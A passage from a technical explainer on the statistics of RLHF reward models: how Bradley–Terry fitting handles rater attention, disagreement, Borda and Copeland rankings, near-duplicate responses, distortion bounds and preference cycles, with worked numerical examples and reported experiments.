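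Defaults can also reverse a preference. If B is better by 4 but β is only 0.1, and A's attractive format adds 1 to its log-odds, A's log-odds of being preferred are 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so about 65% of raters prefer the worse response. This reversal may not be visible in the reward model's fit, because if β is constant and each response has a fixed bonus b for its format, the scores r = β · u + b reproduce every preference probability exactly. If β varies between pairs, there may be no scores that do so.

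### Why choices alone cannot separate the terms

Xing proves that labels cannot generally distinguish utility, attention and defaults. Let ℓᵢⱼ be the log-odds that raters prefer response i to response j. Choose any utilities v, even ones that reverse the true ranking, and any non-negative βᵢⱼ. Then set the default for each pair to

ηᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ − βᵢⱼ · (vᵢ − vⱼ)

Adding βᵢⱼ · (vᵢ − vⱼ) to this default gives ℓᵢⱼ, so the invented utilities predict exactly the same choices as the true ones. Collecting more labels or using a larger network therefore can't rule out the invented utilities.

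Assuming that there are no defaults helps only partly. Any utilities that put the majority's choice first in every compared pair then fit the data, with

βᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ / (vᵢ − vⱼ)

The labels now determine which response in a pair is better, but not by how much. All the rows below predict that 80% of raters prefer A, which means log-odds of 1.386:

| Utility of A minus utility of B | β | η |
|---|---|---|
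| 1.386 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 2.886 |

The proof relies on letting β and η take any value for every pair, but developers can restrict these values. If they randomly show A on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a fixed preference for the left-hand response adds η to A's log-odds in one arrangement and subtracts it in the other, so averaging the two log-odds removes the effect of this preference. Random placement doesn't remove a default that belongs to the response itself, such as a preference for its format. Developers also can't use it to tell whether raters paid equal attention to every pair.

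Xing's analysis of 31,854 choices by 25 people gives some direct evidence that β varies. The participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. One step of difference added between 0.45 and 2.70 to a person's log-odds of choosing the closer bar, so at one step the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at a bar because they already favour it. The experiment measured variation between people on a visual task, so it doesn't show how attention varies between pairs of chatbot responses.

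### How many labels it takes to learn which response is better

Low attention also makes it expensive to learn even the order. Suppose that the utility difference is either δ or −δ, that β is known and that there is no default. Xing derives a minimum number of independent labels, n, for deciding between the two possibilities:

1. If A is better, a label favours A with probability q = σ(βδ). If B is better, the probability is 1 − q.
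2. The KL divergence between these two cases is (2q − 1) · ln[q/(1 − q)] for one label, which equals βδ · tanh(βδ/2). For n labels it is n times as large.
3. To keep the chance of error at or below α in both cases, the probability of some set of outcomes must differ between the cases by at least 1 − 2α. Pinsker's inequality limits this difference to the square root of half the divergence.

Combining these steps gives

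n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / [βδ · tanh(βδ/2)] ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (βδ)²

For an error rate of 5% and βδ = 0.4, as in the 59.9% preference example, the first bound gives a minimum of 21 labels. A simple majority vote would need about 67. If β is ten times smaller, the minimum rises to 2,026 and a majority vote needs about 6,800. At β = 0, the labels are coin tosses and no number of them is enough. A network can pool labels from similar pairs, which helps supply the required labels but doesn't reduce the number required.

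In Xing's model, each label's information about the utility difference is at most β²/4, so if raters split evenly because they can't see the difference, more labels of the same kind add almost nothing. This bound matters for deciding which pairs to label, because in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model a label is most informative about the gap when raters split evenly, so evenly split pairs can seem the best ones to label. Raising β tenfold on a pair with βδ = 0.04 would reduce the minimum number of labels about a hundredfold. Xing suggests testing whether more time, better access to information or help from AI would make raters' comparisons more informative.

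## What the score means when raters disagree

When raters disagree about a single pair, the score gap moves towards zero. With three or more responses, disagreement can also prevent the gaps from matching every pair's log-odds, because each response has only one score. If the scores are otherwise unrestricted, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss then ranks the responses by Borda score, the average probability that a rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

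*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this result for reward models trained on choices that depend on what the paper calls hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the rater is and, if developers have pooled labels from several tasks, which instructions the rater followed.

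### Why the loss ranks responses by Borda score

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that assumes unlimited labels, a separate score for every response, and pairs formed by drawing two responses independently from the same pool. P(y ≻ z) is the probability that a random rater prefers y to z. A response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2.

1. For one pair, the slope of the loss is the predicted probability minus the true one. Changing r(y) affects only the comparisons that involve y, so the slope with respect to r(y) is proportional to the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) over randomly drawn alternatives z.
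2. At the minimum this slope is zero, which gives

Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)] = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

3. Define f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))]. This function is the same for every response, and it always rises with t because σ does.
4. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), a response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward score.

The equation in step 2 means that the reward model predicts every response's average win rate correctly, even if it predicts individual pairs badly. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Zermelo's paper on tournaments. Zermelo assumed that the true probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the ranking result holds without that assumption.

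Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on the squared scores, which keeps the best-fitting scores finite. The penalty adds a term to f that rises with the score, so the order is still the Borda order.

The proof requires unrestricted scores. Suppose a reward model scores a response by multiplying its length by a learned weight, and every rater ranks a 500-word response first, a 100-word response second, and a 110-word response third. The best fit makes the weight positive, because the 500-word response is preferred to both of the others and is much longer than either. The 110-word response then scores higher than the 100-word one, although every rater prefers the 100-word one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that such violations of a unanimous preference can occur when scores are weighted sums of features, for a broad family of losses that includes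 the Bradley–Terry loss.

### An example with five raters

Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. If the raters compare all three pairs equally often and always follow their rankings, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C:

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted gap | Share that the gap predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
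| A and B | 60% | −0.31 | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 1.24 | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 1.55 | 82% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. None of the three score gaps matches the log-odds for its pair, but the model's average win rates match the raters'. A wins 60% of its comparisons, and the model's predictions for A, 42% against B and 78% against C, also average 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, while C wins 20% of its comparisons.

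*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same set of rankings, with colours in place of responses, and calls the result counterintuitive. Voting theorists call A the Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the Condorcet winner always has the highest score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that this isn't guaranteed when the model doesn't hold.

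Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Here the three raters who like A best could falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and A, still at 60%, would come first.

### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

If the same five raters compared only A with B, the score gap would be ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in A's favour. B scores higher in the full set because it always beats C, while A loses to C two times in five. The score gap between A and B therefore depends on how often each is compared with C.

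If raters compare A with B twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A and B both score 1.39 above C. If they compare A with B more often than that, A ranks first. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change either result.

A language model often generates both responses in a pair. If it draws them independently, the estimand is a response's average win rate against that model's output. Generating the pairs with a different model could therefore change how the same responses rank.

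Some developers choose pairs in other ways, for example by matching strong responses with each other. The best-fitting scores still predict the right total number of wins for each response, but the responses are no longer compared with a common set of alternatives. A response could win most of its comparisons because it was paired only with poor ones, so ranking responses by score can give a different order from ranking them by raw win rate.

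### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in several slightly different ways. Suppose the pool contains A, C and four versions of B, that raters split evenly between any two versions of B, and that they compare all pairs equally often. A still wins 60% of the time against every opponent. Each version of B now faces A, three other versions of B, and C, so its average win rate is

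(0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.58

A now ranks first because the extra paraphrases reduce the share of comparisons in which B is compared with C, its easiest opponent, even though they add no information about what raters want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a duplicate that is similar enough to the original gives the two nearly equal scores and leaves all the other scores nearly the same. They prove that the usual fitting method does not meet this definition.

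Their alternative gives each response a weight and multiplies the loss for a pair by the weights of both responses. It treats every possible response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of this space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Four paraphrases split one region, so together they count about as much as a single response.

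Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust, assuming that preferences change smoothly across the space. They also tested it on responses to a single prompt, with language models as raters, and found that adding near-duplicates changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. The method depends on a sensible measure of similarity, because two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" might be close together in the space but should not share one response's weight.

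The same weakness affects leaderboards that rank language models with Bradley–Terry scores. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival moved one model from 19th place to 4th.

### What majority-voted labels produce

Developers who reduce each pair's labels to a majority vote change the voting rule as well as the size of the gaps. A response's average win rate becomes the share of its pairwise contests that it wins by majority. Copeland's rule ranks responses by this share. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

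Real panels are small, so their verdicts vary and the result lies between those of the two rules. A overtakes B once more than two-thirds of the verdicts favour A in each of its comparisons. If developers draw panels from a large pool with the same 60–40 split, three-person panels favour A 64.8% of the time, so B still ranks first. Five-person panels favour A 68.3% of the time, so A ranks first. A developer might use three raters instead of five to save money without realising that this changes which response wins.

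*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defends RLHF in response to the finding that it violates almost all the basic conditions of voting theory. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the paper shows that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and selects Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Copeland's rule makes this plausible, because a pair with one label has a one-sided record, as does a pair labelled by majority vote. But the "majority" for each pair is then just one evaluator's preference. A network that pools similar pairs would again estimate how raters split, which brings back the Borda ranking.

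*Differential Voting* (2026) shows that the choice of loss function implicitly selects a voting rule, and studies losses intended to reproduce Copeland's rule. Developers could also postpone choosing a rule by training a model to predict the preference probability for every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that these probabilities are enough to compute either a Borda or a Copeland ranking. They also prove that, among rules that award points for each position in a rater's ranking, only Borda's can be computed from pairwise probabilities alone.

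### How the strength of a preference disappears

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students in the United States apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to omit the information. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

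Suppose 80% of users prefer leaving the information out, by 1 unit of utility, and 20% prefer including it, by 10 units. Including it raises average utility by

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

If all users consistently choose what they prefer, 20% of the labels favour including the information, and the score gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The gap would be the same whether the minority's benefit were 1 unit or 1,000.

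Noisy choices preserve some information about strength. Suppose that each user instead follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same rationality, β:

| β | Labels that favour including the information | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| Very large | 20% | −1.39 |

At β = 0.1, the majority's choices are split almost evenly, while the minority, who need the grant, choose the response with the information 73% of the time. The stronger preference therefore has more effect on the total, and the gap has the right sign. This holds for any β below about 0.5. At higher values, the minority's choices are almost unanimous and can't shift much further, while the majority's keep shifting towards leaving the information out.

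Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters always follow their preferences, a response's Borda score equals its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. A response at the 90th percentile of someone's ranking therefore gets the same addition to its score whether that person finds it slightly better than the alternatives or urgently needs it.

### When the ranking matches average utility

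The Borda order can still match the order of average utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues write a rater's utility for a response as the average over all raters plus a deviation. They prove that the orders match if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses. They also assume that the difference between two deviations is positive as often as negative and is often close to zero. Normally distributed deviations meet this requirement.

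The grant example does not meet the condition. If leaving the information out has a utility of 0 for everyone, its deviation is always 0. Including it has an average utility of 1.2, with deviations of −2.2 for most users and 8.8 for the rest. The condition is more plausible when disagreement comes from many small differences in taste that affect all responses alike, and least plausible when content matters a great deal to a few people.

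Developers can't detect every failure by checking whether most raters prefer the response with the higher average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Response B has a utility of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the rest, and response C has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most raters prefer the response with the higher average. But B's Borda score is 0.60 and A's is 0.57, so B gets the highest reward score.

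No other way of processing the comparisons can solve the problem in general. Suppose response A has a utility of 0 for everyone. In one population, B has a utility of 3 for half the raters and −1 for the other half, so B is better by 1 on average. In another population, the utilities are 1 and −3, so B is worse by 1 on average. Raters split evenly between A and B in both populations, so the labels can't be used to tell the populations apart.

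Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model, even with two raters, two responses and unlimited labels. Suppose one rater's log-odds of preferring A are 5 and the other's are 0. On average, they choose A 74.7% of the time. That rate would be the same if their log-odds were 50 and −0.03, because a rater with log-odds of 5 already chooses A almost every time. The average log-odds are 2.5 in the first case and 25 in the second, but the fitted reward gap is 1.08 in both.

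These proofs assume that the labels reveal only the overall share for each pair. Several comparisons from each rater can supply more information.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how serious the loss of information can become. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population on which it does worst. A distortion of 1 means the method loses none of the achievable utility, and a distortion of 2 means it can lose half.

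In their model, every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. Many of their results depend on the number

k = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If a rater would choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and k is 2.34.

The number k measures how much the logistic curve bends. The curve's slope at zero is 1/4, so a small utility difference d moves the probability of a choice away from 50% by about βd/4. A difference of 1 moves it by σ(β) − 1/2, which is only 1/k of the β/4 that this approximation would give. Weak preferences therefore have up to k times as much influence per unit of utility as strong ones.

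Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a population for which no method can do better than k if each rater supplies one comparison. Suppose 1% of raters give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 99% give the special response 0 and every other response about 0.0043. At β = 4.6, the few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so the labels split evenly on every pair. The special response has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but the labels don't distinguish it from the rest, so with many responses a method can hardly do better than pick one at random.

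The table gives their bounds for unlimited labels:

| Method | No limit on how far the policy moves | Limited KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least k | At least k |
| RLHF or DPO | Above k, at most k² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | k | k |

Nash learning trains a policy whose responses raters prefer, on average, at least half the time to those of any other permitted policy. It uses the pairwise probabilities without reducing them to one score per response. At β = 4.6, its distortion is at most 2.34, compared with an upper bound of 5.50 for RLHF with no limit on how far the policy can move.

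The KL limit makes RLHF's worst case much worse because it can rule out the response that most comparisons involved. Consider three responses, with β = 4.6:

| Response | Utility for 96% of raters | Utility for 4% of raters | Average utility | Win rate against F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

If nearly all the comparisons involve F, E scores higher than D because it beats F slightly more often than D does, even though about 70% of choices would favour D in a direct comparison with E. The wrong order does no harm if the policy can learn to write F. But if the starting model almost never writes F, the KL limit prevents the policy from learning to write it, and training moves the policy from D to E. The policy's average utility is then less than a fifth of what it could have been.

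Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if developers can choose arbitrarily which pairs to compare. These results are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't measure how much utility RLHF loses with real raters.

The exponential case requires a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without a mismatch. A follow-up, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, shows that RLHF without a mismatch can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. It also shows that the loss from a mismatch is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train.

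### Broad acceptability and strong minority needs

Whether a Borda ranking summarises disagreement well depends on what the raters disagree about. Halpern and colleagues write that this ranking favours responses acceptable to many people over those with narrower but deeper support. In the five-rater example, every rater ranks B first or second, but two rank A last. If those two find A offensive and the other three only slightly prefer it to B, choosing B seems right.

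But the ranking would be the same if the three raters badly needed A and the other two only slightly preferred B, so the reward model scores the compromise highest in both cases. In the grant example, the response most people find acceptable fails the students with the most at stake.

Giving more weight to strong preferences can mean serving the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite harmful. A Borda ranking limits the influence of a small group that feels intensely about a political question, for the same reason it limits the influence of low-income students. Average utility also requires a way to compare different people's utilities, which pairwise choices don't provide.

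Critics of Borda's rule say it rewards blandness. A distinctive answer that half the raters love and the other half dislike has a middling average win rate, so an answer that most people find fairly good can beat it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some chatbots seem to give "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. This is a prediction from the mathematics, and testing it would require training otherwise identical chatbots with different voting rules.

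### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect disagreement that a single score hides. In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. One version outputs the mean m and standard deviation s of a normal distribution. If the scores of y₁ and y₂ are independent, the predicted probability that a rater prefers y₁ is

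Φ[(m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the logistic function. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Both versions train on ordinary comparison labels and don't require the raters' identities.

The method can distinguish a divisive response from a mediocre one because the divisive response's win rate depends little on the alternative. A response that half the raters love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against both good and bad alternatives, while a mediocre response loses to the good ones and beats the bad ones.

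In an artificial test, the responses were numbers between 0 and 1. A number below 0.8 had a utility equal to itself, while a higher number had a utility of either twice itself or zero, with equal probability. The response 0.9 therefore had an average utility of 0.9 but a Borda score of only 0.5, while the response 0.79 had a Borda score of 0.89. Ordinary reward scores followed the Borda scores closely. The distributional models correctly predicted a wide spread for the numbers above 0.8.

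Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 2 7B, an open language model, on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. When a model is trained on both kinds of label, its input doesn't include which standard the rater applied. In the original data the model could infer the standard from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part are attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore used another language model, GPT-3.5, to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

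They measured hidden context with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses' means and not from the spread around each mean. A lower r² indicates more hidden context:

| Training labels | r², normal distribution | r², ten fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest r² for the mixed labels. Their values for the same labels differ so much that a single r² means little by itself, and r² is useful mainly for comparing datasets when it is calculated with the same version.

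The team also tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other gave the harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher. The cautious variants ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean, so that a wide spread counted against a response:

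| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten fixed scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

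Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, since both versions had higher jailbreak rates than the ordinary model when responses were ranked by mean score. The improvement came from the cautious ranking. With ten fixed scores, it reduced the number of harmful responses that scored higher from 47 under the ordinary model to 25, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. With the normal distribution, the number fell only from 47 to 38, which could be due to chance. The researchers tested only how the reward models ranked existing responses, and did not train a chatbot with them.

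A cautious ranking, which scores each response by a low percentile of its utilities, suits this case because a response that is helpful by one standard and dangerous by the other should usually lose. In the grant example, it would push the information further down when it should move up. A few students urgently need that information and most find it slightly annoying, so its utilities are also widely spread.

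## Preferences that no single score can reproduce

The five raters who disagreed about A, B and C produced preference rates that no three scores could match. Bradley–Terry scores can match a set of preference rates if and only if the log-odds of those rates add up to zero around every loop of compared responses. When they don't, more labels bring the scores closer to the best available approximation, but some predicted probabilities stay wrong.

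### The cycle condition

For three responses, the score gaps around a loop always cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

If every score gap equals the log-odds for its pair, the log-odds must also sum to zero around every loop. Xing proves the converse for preference rates strictly between 0% and 100%: if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, there are scores whose gaps equal them. One response gets a score of zero, and every other response gets the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons leading from it to the first. All chains between the same two responses give the same total, so each gap equals its pair's log-odds.

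The clearest violation is a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Three consistent raters can produce one if they rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has log-odds of ln 2, so the sum around the loop is 3 × 0.693, or 2.08, whereas a single score would make it zero. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that any longer Condorcet cycle contains one with three responses, so checking every triple is enough to determine whether any cycle exists.

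The condition can also fail when the majorities are consistent. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model requires 90% to prefer A to C, because the odds multiply. If the true figure is 80%, the log-odds around the loop sum to 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.39 = 0.81 instead of 0. The scores can still rank the three responses correctly, but can't match all three rates.

In many preference datasets a typical response appears in only one comparison, so there are hardly any loops, and a separate score for every response could match any rates. The condition still matters because a network gives similar responses similar scores. For example, raters may tend to prefer brief answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to funny ones, and funny answers to brief ones. These preferences form a loop, so a network that scores answers by type can't reproduce all three, even if no response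 appears in two pairs.

### What training returns when the condition fails

The expected loss is lowest for the scores whose predictions diverge least from the true rates, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it, as the decomposition derived earlier shows. In the Condorcet cycle with rates of two-thirds, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693. Predicting the true rates would lower the loss to 0.637, but no set of scores can produce those predictions.

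Changing how often raters compare each pair is enough to create a ranking, even if their preferences remain as symmetrical as before. If they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit puts A 0.13 above C and C 0.13 above B.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this account in the same artificial setting as before. They started from preference probabilities that followed the Bradley–Terry model, then disturbed them along loops of three responses, making A more likely to beat B, B more likely to beat C, and C more likely to beat A. Each response gained as many expected wins from one opponent as it lost to another, so the best-fitting scores stayed the same while the probabilities no longer fitted any scores. They then trained networks on labels from both versions:

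| Labels | Error in scores, original | Error in scores, disturbed | Error in probabilities, original | Error in probabilities, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approached the same target in both versions, but the disturbed version's predictions were 3.1 to 4.3 points worse at every number of labels tested. The researchers chose the size of the disturbance, so the experiment confirms what the loss converges to but does not estimate the error in real data.

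### A reversed ranking in which every majority is right

In the five-rater example, B scored highest although most raters preferred A. That reversal came from disagreement among the raters. Xing constructs a similar reversal in which all raters have the same utilities, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and only their attention varies from pair to pair. They easily notice the difference between B and C but tend to overlook A's advantages over both.

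With attention multipliers of 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C, solving for the best fit with equally frequent pairs gives scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C:

| Pair | Utility difference | Log-odds | Raters who prefer the first | Share that the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88.1% | 75.2% |

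Most raters choose the better response in every pair, yet B ends up above A. The order follows the Borda scores, as it must when scores are unrestricted. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, and B is ahead only because one of its comparisons is easy. The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, almost as much as in the Condorcet cycle. The majorities here are consistent, however, so a developer who checked only for that would find no problem.

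### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing tested whether real preferences break the condition, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for one. The data included 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. After dropping ties (31% of the total) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 connected models.

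The test splits the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds and weighted by the number of votes. Because each pair has a limited number of votes, some cyclic part would appear by chance even if the Bradley–Terry model were true. To measure this effect, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulated sets, and few had a share as large as the observed 4.2% (p = 0.008).

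The result holds up only partly when the analysis is changed. It remained significant when Xing set the minimum number of votes per pair at 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened it to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when the data also included rarely compared pairs. The excess was largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematical ones, but there were too few votes to test each subject properly. The votes also combine many people and prompts, which can produce cycles by itself, as the example of the three consistent raters shows. So the test is evidence against a single score for these votes, but it provides little evidence about whether limited attention is the reason.

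The cycles were also small. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for sampling noise. When raters split evenly on a pair, a prediction that is off by about 2 percentage points loses 0.0013 bits. Xing's reversal example loses 0.06 bits per comparison, over 40 times the corrected figure, and the Condorcet cycle loses 0.08.

The failure therefore hardly matters for predicting votes between whole language models, where errors from other sources are much larger. The judges that Li and colleagues trained to predict preference rates were typically off by more than 20 points on individual pairs. The failure matters more for training a policy. An error of 2 points near an even split is a gap of about 0.08 logits, which is enough to reverse the order of two close responses. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, that gap changes the odds between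 them by a factor of about 2.2.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to reward models, which score individual responses to one prompt. Averaging over prompts can cancel cycles that exist on particular prompts or create cycles that exist on none of them. Measuring cycles on a single prompt directly would take many votes on every pair among several responses to it.

### When the score measures which source a response came from

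Some datasets satisfy the cycle condition because of how developers built them, whatever anyone prefers. Suppose that developers take every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model, without asking raters. Let p₊(y | x) be the probability that the strong model writes response y to prompt x, and p₋(y | x) the same for the weak model. If the two models write independently, the odds that y₁ is the chosen response in a pair with y₂ are

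[p₊(y₁ | x) · p₋(y₂ | x)] / [p₊(y₂ | x) · p₋(y₁ | x)]

Pukdee and colleagues point out that this is a ratio of two terms, one for each response, so the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with the score

r(x, y) = ln[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

The score is the log of how many times more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write the response. Suppose the strong model uses a bulleted list in 60% of its answers and the weak model in 20%, and the reward model's only input is whether the answer has a list. An answer with a list scores ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, and one without scores ln(0.4/0.8), or −0.69. The gap of 1.79 means odds of 6 to 1 in favour of the list, although nobody judged lists to be better. If both models make factual errors equally often, and the errors are unrelated to any other difference between the models, an error doesn't change the score.

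The score can still be useful when the strong model's answers differ from the weak model's mainly in ways people care about. But the log-odds describe how likely it is that the strong model wrote a given answer, and calling them a preference depends on the developers' assumption that the strong model's answer is always better.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that for any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, one can construct two independent sources that would produce the same probabilities, but the labels need not have come from such sources. When raters choose between two responses from the same model, the chosen and rejected responses are normally not independent, because whether a rater rejects a response depends on the response it is compared with. The Bradley–Terry model may still fit those choices, since independence is sufficient for a fit but not necessary.

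Editing breaks the independence more obviously. If a developer corrects a flawed response and records the corrected version as the winner, the rejected text almost determines the chosen one, so the probability of the pair is no longer a product of two separate terms. Suppose that editors shorten long answers, add examples to short ones, and expand answers with examples into long ones, all equally often. Each type of answer then appears as often among the winners as among the losers, so the formula above gives all three types a score of zero and predicts that the edited version wins 50% of the time, when it actually wins every time. No scores for the three types can reproduce these preferences, because the preferences form a loop.

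Not every set of edits does this. If editors only remove errors, a score that falls as the number of errors rises orders every pair correctly. Pukdee and colleagues therefore treat edited pairs as a warning that the model may not fit. They add that independence is hard to test directly in data as complex as text.

### When a unanimous preference is reversed

A reward model can also fail to reproduce preferences that satisfy the cycle condition because its scores are too restricted. If each response has a separate score and raters compare all pairs equally often, a response that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* showed that this is no longer guaranteed when the score is a weighted sum of features.

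Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simpler explanation of how this happens, using a single rater. Suppose that responses have two features, detail and accuracy, measured relative to an average answer, and that the rater gives accuracy twice the weight of detail. The reward model has to learn its own two weights, whose squares must add up to 1:

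| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Rater's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the fitted model scores C lower. A is much more detailed than B or C, so a large weight on detail makes two of the three comparisons easiest to predict. B and C are nearly the same, so getting their order wrong adds little to the loss. The best fit puts a weight of almost 1 on detail and only 0.06 on accuracy. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget, most of which goes to the comparisons with the largest effect on the loss.

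Ordinary training has no such fixed limit, but disagreement between raters has a similar effect, because opposing labels keep the score gaps, and therefore the weights, from growing. The original proof uses two groups of raters who disagree about most pairs among six responses, but both prefer one response to a near-copy of it. The disputed pairs determine the weights, which rank the near-copy above the response that both groups prefer.

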